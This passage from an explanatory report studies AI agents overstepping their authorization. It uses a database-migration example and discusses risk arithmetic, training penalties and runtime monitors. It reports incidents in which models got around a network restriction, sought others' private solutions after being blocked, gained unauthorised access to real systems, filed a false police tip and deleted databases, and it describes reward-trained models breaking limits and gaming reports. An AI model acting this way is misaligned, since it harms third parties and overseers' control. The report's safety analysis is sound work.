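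Such short runs also can't give a weekly figure, because the temptations in the test were deliberately packed into a few minutes and nobody knows how many the agent will meet in a week. A 19.2 percent chance of a breach in every 35 turns would make a breach within 2,000 turns practically certain, but only if the temptations kept coming at the same rate.

### How small risks add up

A more useful starting point is the chance p that a single action breaks a limit. By the same reasoning as for independent decisions about a standing limit, the chance of at least one breach in n actions is

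P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 2,000, P is about 86 percent. The value of p is an assumption, since no study has measured it for work like the migration. To keep the risk for the whole run to 1 percent, the agent could break a limit only about once in 200,000 actions. Even if breaches are independent of each other, it would take roughly 600,000 test actions without a breach to show that level of reliability with 95 percent confidence.

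The evidence suggests that an agent tends to go beyond its permission repeatedly in particular situations. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in each configuration, giving 720 pairings of an agent with a task. If every pairing carried the same 19.2 percent risk on each attempt, about 47 percent of them would show at least one breach in three attempts. Only 24 percent did. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern. For the three models that drifted most, a task that produced any drift produced it in 83 to 86 percent of attempts. Testing an agent in many different situations therefore reveals more than repeating the same test.

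Repeated attempts at a task differ from successive actions in one run, but an agent that has misread a limit is likely to keep misreading it. Suppose that in one migration out of ten, the agent wrongly concludes that the ban on deletion doesn't cover duplicates and then breaks the ban in 1 percent of its actions, while in the other nine it never does. The average risk per action is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of a breach in any one migration is about 10 percent instead of 86 percent.

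In general, if the risk p differs from run to run but stays constant within each run, the chance of at least one breach is

P = 1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ]

where E is the average over runs. This is never higher than the figure calculated from the average p. The total number of breaches doesn't fall, however. Over a thousand migrations, either assumption gives about 2,000 breaches. With independent risks, they are spread across about 865 companies. With the misunderstanding, about 100 companies suffer 20 each, which is much worse for a company whose agent is deleting records.

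The risk per action can also grow during a run. If p is 0.1 percent for the first thousand actions and 0.3 percent for the second thousand, perhaps because a summary has dropped a rule, the chance of at least one breach rises to 98 percent. The actual chance could therefore be higher or lower than 86 percent. The 86 percent figure mainly shows that a short test with no breaches is weak evidence that a long run will have none.

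### OpenAI's long-running model

Agents have crossed limits in real work too. Qu and colleagues cite two cases that resemble the migration. In 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the live database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored beside it during a migration.

The July post in which OpenAI mentioned forgotten instructions describes other problems during internal use of a long-running model, the one that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In one test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the challenge's public rules and submitted them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. To do so, it spent an hour getting past a restriction on access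 to outside networks.

Earlier models had given up when they reached the same restriction. This fits the idea that stronger agents overstep partly because they can get further, though it is a single example. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it. Nobody was obviously harmed, and the field may have benefited, but OpenAI could no longer decide whether to publish the method.

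In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions belonging to other systems and kept trying after a control blocked its first attempt. It told the user that it was getting around the control. The limit was on access to other people's work, and the model should have stopped and asked when it was blocked.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows whole trajectories. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. In one, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to other employees. The post supports the claim of improvement, but it gives no counts from which to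 estimate the remaining risk.

OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The next day, it disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. Both statements can be true, because the report covered internal use of one model and the breakout happened during a test.

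### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had permission to attack only practice targets. The Next Web reports that their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the live internet.

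A misconfiguration doesn't explain every case, because the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose in one test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect released products, so their behaviour may not be typical of those products. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

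These cases don't support a reliable rate. Anthropic found the first three by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, but one of them involved four separate runs. The review also missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident, the January run that could not quit. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found that batch only while gathering material for METR, which is investigating the incidents.

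On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases, some on the websites of federal, state and local government agencies. The models ran commands on other organisations' systems, submitted forms they should not have, and got past restrictions on public data, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the cases included 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which did not process them.

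The best-documented case is a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, during automated testing, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched a description. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

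The model may not have broken any stated rule. But under the law's test of implied authority it clearly went too far, because no agent could reasonably believe that its principal wanted it to give false evidence to the police. Whether the event counts as a violation therefore depends on how one interprets silence in an agent's instructions. AuthorizationBench would have counted it only if false police reports were on the list.

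The White House said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about ten weeks after the tip. The Philadelphia police, who heard about it in October, called the delay "unacceptable". US officials now require AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents, and Anthropic has restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. But a company can notify people only about breaches it has found, so the number of known incidents depends on both how agents behave and how carefully developers search their records.

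## Can limits be trained into the model, or must they be enforced outside it?

After its long-running model overstepped during internal use, OpenAI trained the model further and added a monitor. The company running the migration has fewer options, because it rents its model and can't retrain it. It can choose a model whose developer has trained it to respect limits, and it can put software between that model and the database. Software can enforce a limit such as the 500-dollar cap without relying on the model. But the company can't program limits that nobody has thought of, so in those cases it depends on what the model has learned.

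### The case for training

The company's record doesn't mention renaming the "tel" field, so a program that checks each command against the record won't flag the change. A model can work out that other software may read the field and that the company wouldn't want to break it. It can also infer that a promise to keep the old system up until Thursday rules out taking it offline for maintenance on Wednesday. Only a model can make these inferences, and training is the main way to make it better at them.

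Training can also make a model worse at respecting limits. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Xinjie Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. In one kind of task, the model had to complete computing jobs locally or by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions stated how many requests it could send, but nothing stopped it from sending more.

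In every task that put the reward in conflict with the limits, the model could finish without breaking one, but it could earn more by breaking one. Let R_in be the highest reward available within the limits and R_out the highest reward available outside them. Then

R_in < R_out

The reward in the computing jobs measured useful work accurately. Extra requests produced more output, so this conflict did not come from a badly designed score.

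Shen trained one version of the model on the reward alone. Another version lost λ = 1 from its reward whenever a program found a breach anywhere in the run. Such a penalty makes the best permitted run more attractive than the best forbidden one if

λ > R_out − R_in

The table compares the two versions with the original model on 24 new computing tasks, with two attempts at each task under each allowance.

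| | Original model | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke a limit, small allowance | 27.1 percent | 75.0 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Attempts in which the breach earned more than any permitted strategy could | 12.5 percent | 70.8 percent | 0 percent |
| Average work done, small allowance (1 = all of it) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average work done, large allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

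The version trained on work alone became more productive but broke the limit almost three times as often as the original. A developer who tested only the quality of its work would see the improvement and miss the breaches. The version trained with the penalty was more productive than the original and broke the limit less often. It still used the larger allowance in 94 percent of attempts, so it had not simply become more cautious.

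In a second kind of task, the model had to repair software and publish a report on its checks. The reward depended on the report, so the model could increase its reward without doing the repairs. After training on the reward alone, it broke a limit in all 48 attempts, compared with one in 48 before training. It scored 0.07 for actual repairs, while the version trained with the penalty scored 0.81 and broke no limits.

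Training on work alone can introduce breaches where there were none before. On nine computing tasks, the original model stayed within its allowance in all 36 attempts, but after this training it exceeded the allowance in 32 of 36. Even when tempting tasks made up only a quarter of the training tasks, the trained model made profitable breaches in 98 percent of its attempts at the computing tasks.

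Removing a model's habit of breaking limits is harder than preventing it. Shen continued training a model that had already learned the habit, either with or without the penalty. The model still broke a limit in 34 of 48 attempts at the computing jobs after further training with the penalty, and in 44 of 48 after further training without it.

### How far the lesson carries over

The penalty works only if a program can recognise a breach. If the program notices a share d of all breaches, the model loses dλ on average, and breaking the limit still pays unless

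dλ > R_out − R_in

For a limit that nobody has written down, d is zero, so this kind of training can help only if the model applies what it has learned to limits it was not trained on.

Shen's results on whether limits can be trained into the model are mixed. After training with one shared allowance, the model was tested with a separate allowance for each account and broke these limits in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the original model and 78 for the version trained on work alone.

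Training with the penalty also helped on a different kind of task, in which the model had to prepare a product for release while the approval rules changed. If an owner revised a rule after the model had obtained approval, the model needed new approval before publishing. On 32 new tasks, the version trained with the penalty finished without a breach in 89 percent of attempts, compared with 53 percent for the version trained on work alone. In an earlier set of eight tasks, the original model finished without a breach in nine of 16 attempts, and the version trained with the penalty did so in 15 of 16.

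The transfer from software repair to dividing up a budget was much weaker. On new budget tasks, the original model made profitable breaches in 32 percent of attempts, compared with 45 percent for the version trained on the reward alone and 27 percent for the version trained with the penalty. Counting all breaches, the original and the version trained with the penalty each had them in 39 of 62 attempts. The penalty seems to have kept reward training from making the model worse on budget tasks, without making it much better than the original.

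Shen compared one trained model of each kind, so luck in training may account for part of the differences. The model is also far smaller than those that run for days. Shen expects stronger models to start out safer but suspects they could learn subtler breaches. The instructions in these tasks stated every limit, which matters more for the migration. The results support training as a way to make a model respect stated limits, including some new ones, but they are weak evidence that a model would leave the "tel" field alone.

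### The case for enforcement outside the model

A rule in a prompt has an effect only if the model reads it correctly and acts on it. Shen's original model had the request limit in its instructions but exceeded it in more than a quarter of attempts. The version trained with the penalty still exceeded it in four of 48 attempts.

Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, a position paper without experiments, argues that training shapes a model's tendencies but can't prove that a particular action is authorised. An auditor who asks why an agent was allowed to spend 45 dollars on Wednesday needs to see the permission that covered the payment, because the model's usual good behaviour doesn't show that this payment was authorised.

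Some organisations also have little control over training. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) considers agents that support defence staff. The rules for this work are already binding, but vendors supply the models and update them on their own schedule. The organisation can't retrain them, though it can control the connection between a model and the systems it acts on. The migration company is in the same position. If the vendor updates the model on Wednesday, the new version may respond differently to the same instruction, while a rule in the company's own software stays the same.

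### A runtime monitor, step by step

A runtime monitor is a program outside the model that inspects actions during a run and can block or pause them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for the rules of such a monitor. The company's approval threshold might look like this:

```
rule @large_purchase
trigger purchase
check above_50_dollars
enforce user_inspection
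end
```

Suppose the agent tries to buy $80 of storage. The model produces a purchase request, and the harness holds it while the monitor looks for rules with a matching trigger. The monitor then runs the check, a short function that returns true if the price is over $50. Here it returns true, so the monitor asks a person whether to approve the purchase. For a $45 purchase, the check would return false and the harness would send the order.

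AgentSpec can apply rules before an action, after an action has changed something, or when the agent declares its task finished. With a rule of the last kind, the company could compare the number of records in both databases before accepting that the migration is complete. Besides asking a person, a rule can stop the run, carry out a prepared action or tell the model to reconsider.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules that allow or forbid a tool, depending on what the agent asks it to do. In slightly simplified notation, two rules for the migration might be

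allow purchase when amount ≤ 50

forbid delete_record

Progent checks every request before the harness carries it out. It applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks anything that no rule covers. AgentSpec instead allows actions that no rule covers, so the agent may rename the "tel" field unless somebody has written a rule against it. Progent blocks that change by default, but it also blocks any harmless tool that the company forgot to list.

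Writing rules for every job would take a lot of work, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. A separate program compares each revision with the current rules. If A(P) is the set of requests that the current rules P allow, the new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Anything that would widen the agent's permissions needs approval. A mistake in a revision can therefore take permissions away but cannot quietly add any.

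### How well the monitors worked

AgentSpec, using rules the researchers wrote by hand, caught more than 90 percent of risky programs written by a coding agent. It stopped every hazardous task given to an agent that controls a robot, but the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 59 to 54 percent. It also kept a self-driving system within the traffic rules in all eight scenarios tested. Checking the rules took one to three milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run, so the added delay is no reason to leave them out. However, the researchers had descriptions of the risks when they wrote the rules, and a company would have to anticipate the risks itself.

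Shi and colleagues tested whether outsiders could divert an agent by planting instructions in its data. Progent reduced the attacks' success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent in the AgentDojo tests and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent in another set. These results don't show how often the migration agent would overstep its limits under ordinary pressures, which caused more breaches in AuthorizationBench than malicious instructions did.

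*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee is only as good as its rules, and that it covers the agent's actions but not the text it writes. If the agent has permission to email the project lead, Progent will not block an evening report that falsely says all is well.

The monitor's message to the agent after blocking an action also matters. Progent's standard message gives the reason and then adds, "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". That is good advice for an agent that somebody has misled, but if the agent tried to delete old records because the disk was filling up, it encourages the agent to look for another way to do what the company has forbidden. In that case, the monitor should tell the agent that the company prohibits deletion and instruct it to pause or ask.

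### Twelve purchases of 45 dollars

If the agent starts with its full budget and makes 12 purchases of 45 dollars each, the Progent rule above allows every one because each is below the 50-dollar threshold. Together they cost 540 dollars, which exceeds the 500-dollar cap. A fixed rule that checks one request at a time can't prevent this, and neither can a fixed list of permitted actions.

The monitor needs a memory. If s is the amount already committed and x is the price of the next purchase, the rule is:

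- On Monday, set s = 0.
- Before each purchase, block it if s + x > 500, and ask a person if x > 50.
- If the purchase may go ahead, replace s by s + x and then send the order.
- If the supplier confirms that it declined the payment, replace s by s − x.

After 11 purchases s is 495. The twelfth would bring it to 540, so the monitor blocks it.

Suppose s is 450 and two sub-agents each ask to spend 45 dollars at the same moment. The monitor lets only one request through, because it handles them one at a time and adds the price to s before it sends the order. If it added the price only after payment, both requests would pass the check and the total would be 540. If nobody knows whether a payment went through, the money stays committed. Like any spending record, s must also survive a restart.

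Some languages for writing rules can't express a $500 cap on total spending. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, explains that the simplest logic for statements about the past can't add up numbers. That logic can express "no switch to the new database unless a backup came first", but a running total needs a richer language or a finite encoding. If prices are in whole dollars, the encoding could be a machine with 501 states, one for each total from 0 to 500.

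The 2025 systems could work around this. AgentSpec's checks are ordinary Python functions that can read the run so far, so a programmer could write one that adds up the purchases. But *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such code has to be written afresh for every application and is hard to audit. Progent's language model could lower the limit after each purchase, down to 5 dollars after the eleventh, but the cap would then depend on that model getting the arithmetic right every time.

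### Rules over the whole run

Several systems from 2026 build the memory into the rules. *VIGIL* (2026) evaluates a whole run, so its rules can require one action to come before another. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Google whose rules are patterns over sequences of actions. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the pattern requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, then lets it pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears on an invoice it has read. A rule fixed beforehand could not include that amount, because the agent learns it during the run.

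A language model writes the pattern before the agent starts, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so nothing the agent reads later can influence it. During the run, Sapien tracks every point in the pattern that the agent might have reached and permits an action only if it continues the pattern from at least one of them. When the request refers to a list of jobs stored elsewhere, the pattern contains a gap that Sapien fills once the agent has fetched the list.

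These tighter rules interfered little with ordinary work. Across four models, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 short tasks with Sapien than without any rules. In 80 runs of longer tasks, they completed 43 with Sapien and 45 without. The agent did better on one task, where it had previously run out of turns, because the pattern kept it from straying.

Tiffany and colleagues also measured how much harm the rules still allowed if an outsider controlled the agent completely. The rules blocked 93 to 95 percent of the harmful goals in the short tasks but only 62 to 85 percent in the longer ones, which was still about twice as many as simple lists of permitted tools blocked. These figures measure how loose the rules are rather than how often an agent would break a limit, because an ordinary agent wouldn't seek out the harmful goals that remained reachable. They also suggest that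 such rules get looser as tasks get longer.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) finds another gap in AgentSpec, Progent and several of their successors. Their rules are written in advance, and the monitor does not track the task's progress. The migration requires this tracking because the final switch to the new database is allowed only after every table has passed its comparison.

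### Why a duty needs a deadline

Even a monitor with memory can't enforce every limit. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program run and halt it. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, these policies must be safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens.

Let E again be the set of permitted trajectories. E is a safety property if every forbidden trajectory has a beginning h that is already beyond repair, meaning that

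no trajectory that begins with h is in E

Once the agent has spent 540 dollars, nothing it does later can bring the run back within the budget cap, so the monitor can step in just before the purchase that would exceed it.

"Send the evening report" doesn't have this property, because an agent that hasn't sent the report can still comply by sending it later. A monitor that halted the run at 23:00 might stop an agent that was about to send it, while one that kept waiting would never find a breach during the run.

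"Send the report by 20:00" is different, because a run that reaches 20:01 without a report has permanently failed to meet it. The deadline lets the monitor detect that failure, but the monitor can't prevent it by halting the agent, since halting neither produces a report nor stops time from passing.

Later researchers showed that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce some properties beyond safety. For the migration, the harness could remind the agent at 19:30 and, if necessary, send a short notice of its own at 19:55. The company would then hear something every evening, though an automatic notice can't explain why two tables failed to copy. Sapien has no such remedy, and Tiffany and colleagues state that it doesn't intervene if an agent simply stops working.

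### OpenAI's monitor for whole trajectories

A rule that keeps a record of past purchases can be used to add them up, but not easily to work out what they are for. To catch Tuesday night's split storage purchase, somebody has to recognise that the two payments serve one purpose.

The monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 attempts this sort of judgement. It reviews the run as it develops, looking for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI built it because each step of a run can look acceptable even when the run as a whole produces a result the user would not have approved. The company doesn't explain how the monitor detects these signs, but fixed rules could hardly recognise them, so it presumably relies on a language model.

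When OpenAI replayed some of the model's earlier failures, the new safeguards missed only actions that the company judged low-severity. This result is encouraging but hard to interpret.

OpenAI says only that it replayed "a small set" of situations. If there were 20 and none ended in a serious miss, the true rate of serious misses in similar situations could still be as high as 14 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). The situations also came from the failures that had prompted the new safeguards, so the test was easier than one with unfamiliar failures. Because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, the model didn't necessarily attempt the same action again, so the monitor may not be the reason a replay had no incident.

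OpenAI also judged its own results. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model could end on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out before it ran. Rating this as low severity is reasonable if only the outcome counts, but in the migration a similar command could stop the import halfway through a table. An outside evaluator using a severity scale fixed before the test would have been more convincing.

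### False alarms and missed cases

A monitor can block something the agent was allowed to do, or it can let a breach through. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write AgentSpec's rules, the rules had both problems. A rule meant to prevent harm from spilled liquids banned pouring altogether, so a robot could no longer water a houseplant. A rule against heating unsuitable objects on a stove failed to catch a kettle full of wine.

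The rules the model wrote stopped 87 percent of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, the paper reports that 96 percent of risky cases were stopped but gives the recall as 71 percent. These are ordinarily the same measure, so neither figure is much use.

Even careful rules often raise false alarms. In the coding tests, the hand-written AgentSpec rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers let 58 of them run after judging them harmless. Sapien blocked legitimate work when its rules were based on wrong assumptions about the data. For example, one rule required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", but the booking system listed it as "London Luxury".

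In a long run, false alarms can far outnumber real ones even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose the migration takes 2,000 actions, two of which break a limit. A monitor that catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted actions will raise about 20 false alarms and, on average, 1.8 real ones. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real, so the project lead might well stop checking them closely.

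Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more breaches through. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often. OpenAI has not published the false alarm rate or how those adjustments affected missed breaches.

An exact rule avoids most of this trade-off. If the monitor receives the correct prices, its running total will block only the purchases that would exceed the cap, and it will block all of them. Haryanto therefore proposes checking the exact rules first and then having a language model examine whatever passes. The second check can refuse an action or refer it to a person, but it can't overturn a refusal by the first. Sapien's optional language model checks work in much the same way. At worst, a mistaken model blocks a harmless action or fails to stop a harmful one that the exact rules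 already allowed. Every extra check adds false alarms of its own, so the company should use the second one only for actions that matter, such as payments and emails to customers.

### Which limits suit which method

The choice depends mainly on whether a program can recognise a breach before it happens.

| Limit in the migration | Main safeguard | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete no old records | A database account without the right to delete | Finding another answer to a full disk, or waiting |
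| Spend no more than 500 dollars in total | A rule with memory | Planning purchases so that the money lasts |
| Report by 20:00 every evening | A clock in the harness, with an automatic notice | Writing a report that is true and useful |
| Keep the old system up until Thursday | A block on shutdown commands and an alarm for disk space | Foreseeing that copying will fill the disk |
| Buy only what the job needs | Training, with a monitor that reads the whole run | Nearly everything |
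| Don't break other programs | Training, with a block on changes to the old database's structure | Recognising the less obvious ways to cause harm |

Training a model to respect a limit is still useful when an external rule already prevents breaches. An agent that repeatedly attempts blocked actions wastes time and may never finish its task, whereas one that respects the limit can account for it in its plans from the start. Sapien shows the agent its rules for this reason.

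The two methods can also make up for some of each other's failures. In the earlier example, small, independent risks over 2,000 actions added up to an 86 percent chance of at least one breach. Either a monitor that stops nine breaches in ten or training that makes breaches ten times rarer would reduce that to 18 percent. Together they would reduce it to about 2 percent if they fail independently. But they may fail in the same cases. If the monitor relies on a model of the same family as the agent, both may misread the ban on deletion in the same way, which is another reason to enforce the most important limits with a program that doesn't interpret anything.

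For the "tel" field, the company can combine the methods by blocking every change to the old database's structure and using the monitor's message to direct the agent to propose the change instead. This protects the billing program even though nobody remembered it, but only because somebody guessed that structural changes were risky. If the agent finds a kind of harmful action that nobody anticipated, the only safeguard left is the model's own judgement about whether to go ahead.

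## When should an agent ask, and who may widen its limits?

The migration agent can ask the project lead when the company's record doesn't settle a case, and it must ask about any purchase above 50 dollars. But each question takes somebody's time and may delay the work, and people who get many requests tend to stop reading them.

### What a question costs

Let p be the probability that the company would not want an action, L the loss if the agent takes it anyway, and k the cost of asking, including the lead's attention and any delay. Asking is worthwhile when

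p × L > k

Suppose that at 23:00 the agent needs another 100 dollars for server time. There is a 20 percent chance that the company has a spare server the agent doesn't know about, which would make the purchase a waste. The expected loss from buying without asking is 0.2 × 100 = 20 dollars. Waking the lead costs perhaps 60 dollars in lost sleep and a slow morning. Leaving a message for the morning costs 2 dollars of the lead's time plus the cost of the delay, which might be 5 dollars if the schedule has slack and 400 if the migration would miss its deadline.

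| What the agent does | Expected cost if the schedule has slack | Expected cost if waiting means missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Buys without asking | 20 dollars | 20 dollars |
| Wakes the lead | 60 dollars | 60 dollars |
| Leaves a message for the morning | 7 dollars | 402 dollars |

If there is time to wait, the agent should leave a message. If waiting would put the deadline at risk, buying without asking looks best under the rule, but the record requires approval for a purchase of this size, so the agent should wake the lead. It can use the rule to choose how to ask, but not to skip asking. The agent estimates the probability p itself, and will probably set it too low if it has never heard of the spare server.

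The company can better apply the rule, and can do so on Monday. If it accepts these figures, it could let the agent spend up to 100 dollars on server time at night, which would replace a 60-dollar interruption with an expected loss of 20 dollars. But the agent should ask at any hour before the final switch to the new database if a mistake there might cost 50,000 dollars, because even a 1 percent chance that the company would object makes the expected loss 500 dollars.

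### Do agents that ask overstep less?

In AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues found that agents asked the simulated user a question before completing the task in 31.8 percent of runs. They went beyond their authorization in 14.0 percent of those runs and in 21.6 percent of the others. After adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work, the odds of overstepping were 40 percent lower when the agent asked. The gap varied a good deal. Gemini 3.8 Flash rarely asked, but it overstepped in only three of the 143 runs in which it asked. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort overstepped in 15.3 percent of runs with a question and 16.8 percent of runs without one.

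This association doesn't show that asking causes restraint. An agent that reads the request carefully might be more likely both to ask and to stay within its limits, whatever answer it receives. The tasks also differ in ways that the adjustment doesn't cover. Some tasks may make the limit easier to notice, which would make an agent more likely to ask and less likely to overstep.

Of the runs with a breach, 313 included a question, but in 214 of them the agent asked only after the first breach, too late to prevent it. Excluding those 214 runs makes the breach rate much lower, with only about 5 percent of the remaining runs with a question having a breach afterwards. That figure overstates the benefit of asking, because it covers only runs in which the agent reached its first question without a breach.

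The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it always replied and had instructions to refuse every action on the task's list of violations. Real people may be asleep or give vague answers, and the way an agent frames its request may influence them. Zhang and colleagues say studies with real principals are needed before the association is treated as a causal benefit. A better test would randomly choose which runs must include a question before a doubtful step, then compare breaches between the two groups.

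### When people stop reading

A request for approval prevents harm only if the person who receives it notices what is wrong. If a reviewer catches a share c of unwanted actions, asking is worthwhile when

c × p × L > k

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured something close to c. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

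Suppose one request in 200 hides a mistake that would cost 1,000 dollars, and reading each request takes a dollar's worth of the lead's time. A reviewer who caught every mistake would save an average of 5 dollars per request. One who caught 13.6 percent of them would save 68 cents, and one who caught 5 percent would save 25 cents, both less than the dollar spent reading it.

The true figure for the project lead could be higher, because the testers were not protecting their own work and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces most approvals with an automatic check. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The decline over a session may partly reflect differences between testers, since people who approve quickly may get through more prompts.

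Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them. The high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. The contrast suggests that people look harder at a plan, which gives them a purpose and a method to judge. More direct evidence of carelessness comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

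A prompt may also give even a careful reader too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of these reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving a routine-looking setup script authorises whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A request to email a spreadsheet looks harmless unless the lead knows that the agent pasted customers' phone numbers into it an hour earlier.

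Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on each action separately approved 40 percent of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, and their overall rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, so they still made most decisions one at a time.

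Yan recruited some of the second group later, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Some approvals were probably sincere. All 31 people in that group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm a flight authorised the call. But 17 of 29 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and it is harder to believe that all 17 had thought about it.

For the migration, the company should ask for fewer approvals and include more information in each request. A useful request would include the price, the purpose, the total spent so far and what happens if the lead says no.

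### Interrupting instead of approving

Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience with an agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rise, from 5 percent of turns among new users to around 9 percent among experienced ones. Anthropic attributes these changes to people coming to trust the agent and supervising it differently, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

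The practitioners' accounts in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggest that fatigue could also explain the automatic approvals. Both explanations could be true, and the higher rate of interruptions suggests that people are watching the agent. The figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so they may also reflect who keeps using the product. They come from one company's coding tool, and programmers can often undo an agent's mistakes more easily than other users can.

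Supervision of this kind works when a person is nearby. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% last around 45 minutes. But the project lead checks the migration once a day and can't interrupt a purchase at 02:00.

An agent that works overnight has to know when to stop and ask. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, and on hard tasks it asks more often than people interrupt it. In a sample of its stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so these figures don't show that its questions are necessary or well timed.

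### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classifies agents into five levels by the role they leave to the user. The level is a design decision, so the same model with the same tools can work at any of them.

| Level | User's role | How the work is shared | In the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The lead writes the import script and the agent suggests corrections |
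| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any part | The lead cleans the phone numbers while the agent copies tables |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and seeks the user's views along the way | The agent asks which tables the sales team needs first |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is blocked or needs a signature | The agent asks for the 100 dollars |
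| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only read logs or switch it off | The agent buys the server time |

An agent's level determines little about the rest of its envelope. A level 4 agent might have a budget of 500 dollars or 50,000, and it may or may not be allowed to delete records. The level also doesn't determine who approves actions, what happens if nobody answers, or which actions are important enough to need approval. The essay lists the last of these as an open problem, along with the danger that a badly behaved agent could exploit an inattentive approver to gain more autonomy. A single job can also mix levels. The migration agent copies tables much as a level 5 agent would but makes large purchases at level 4.

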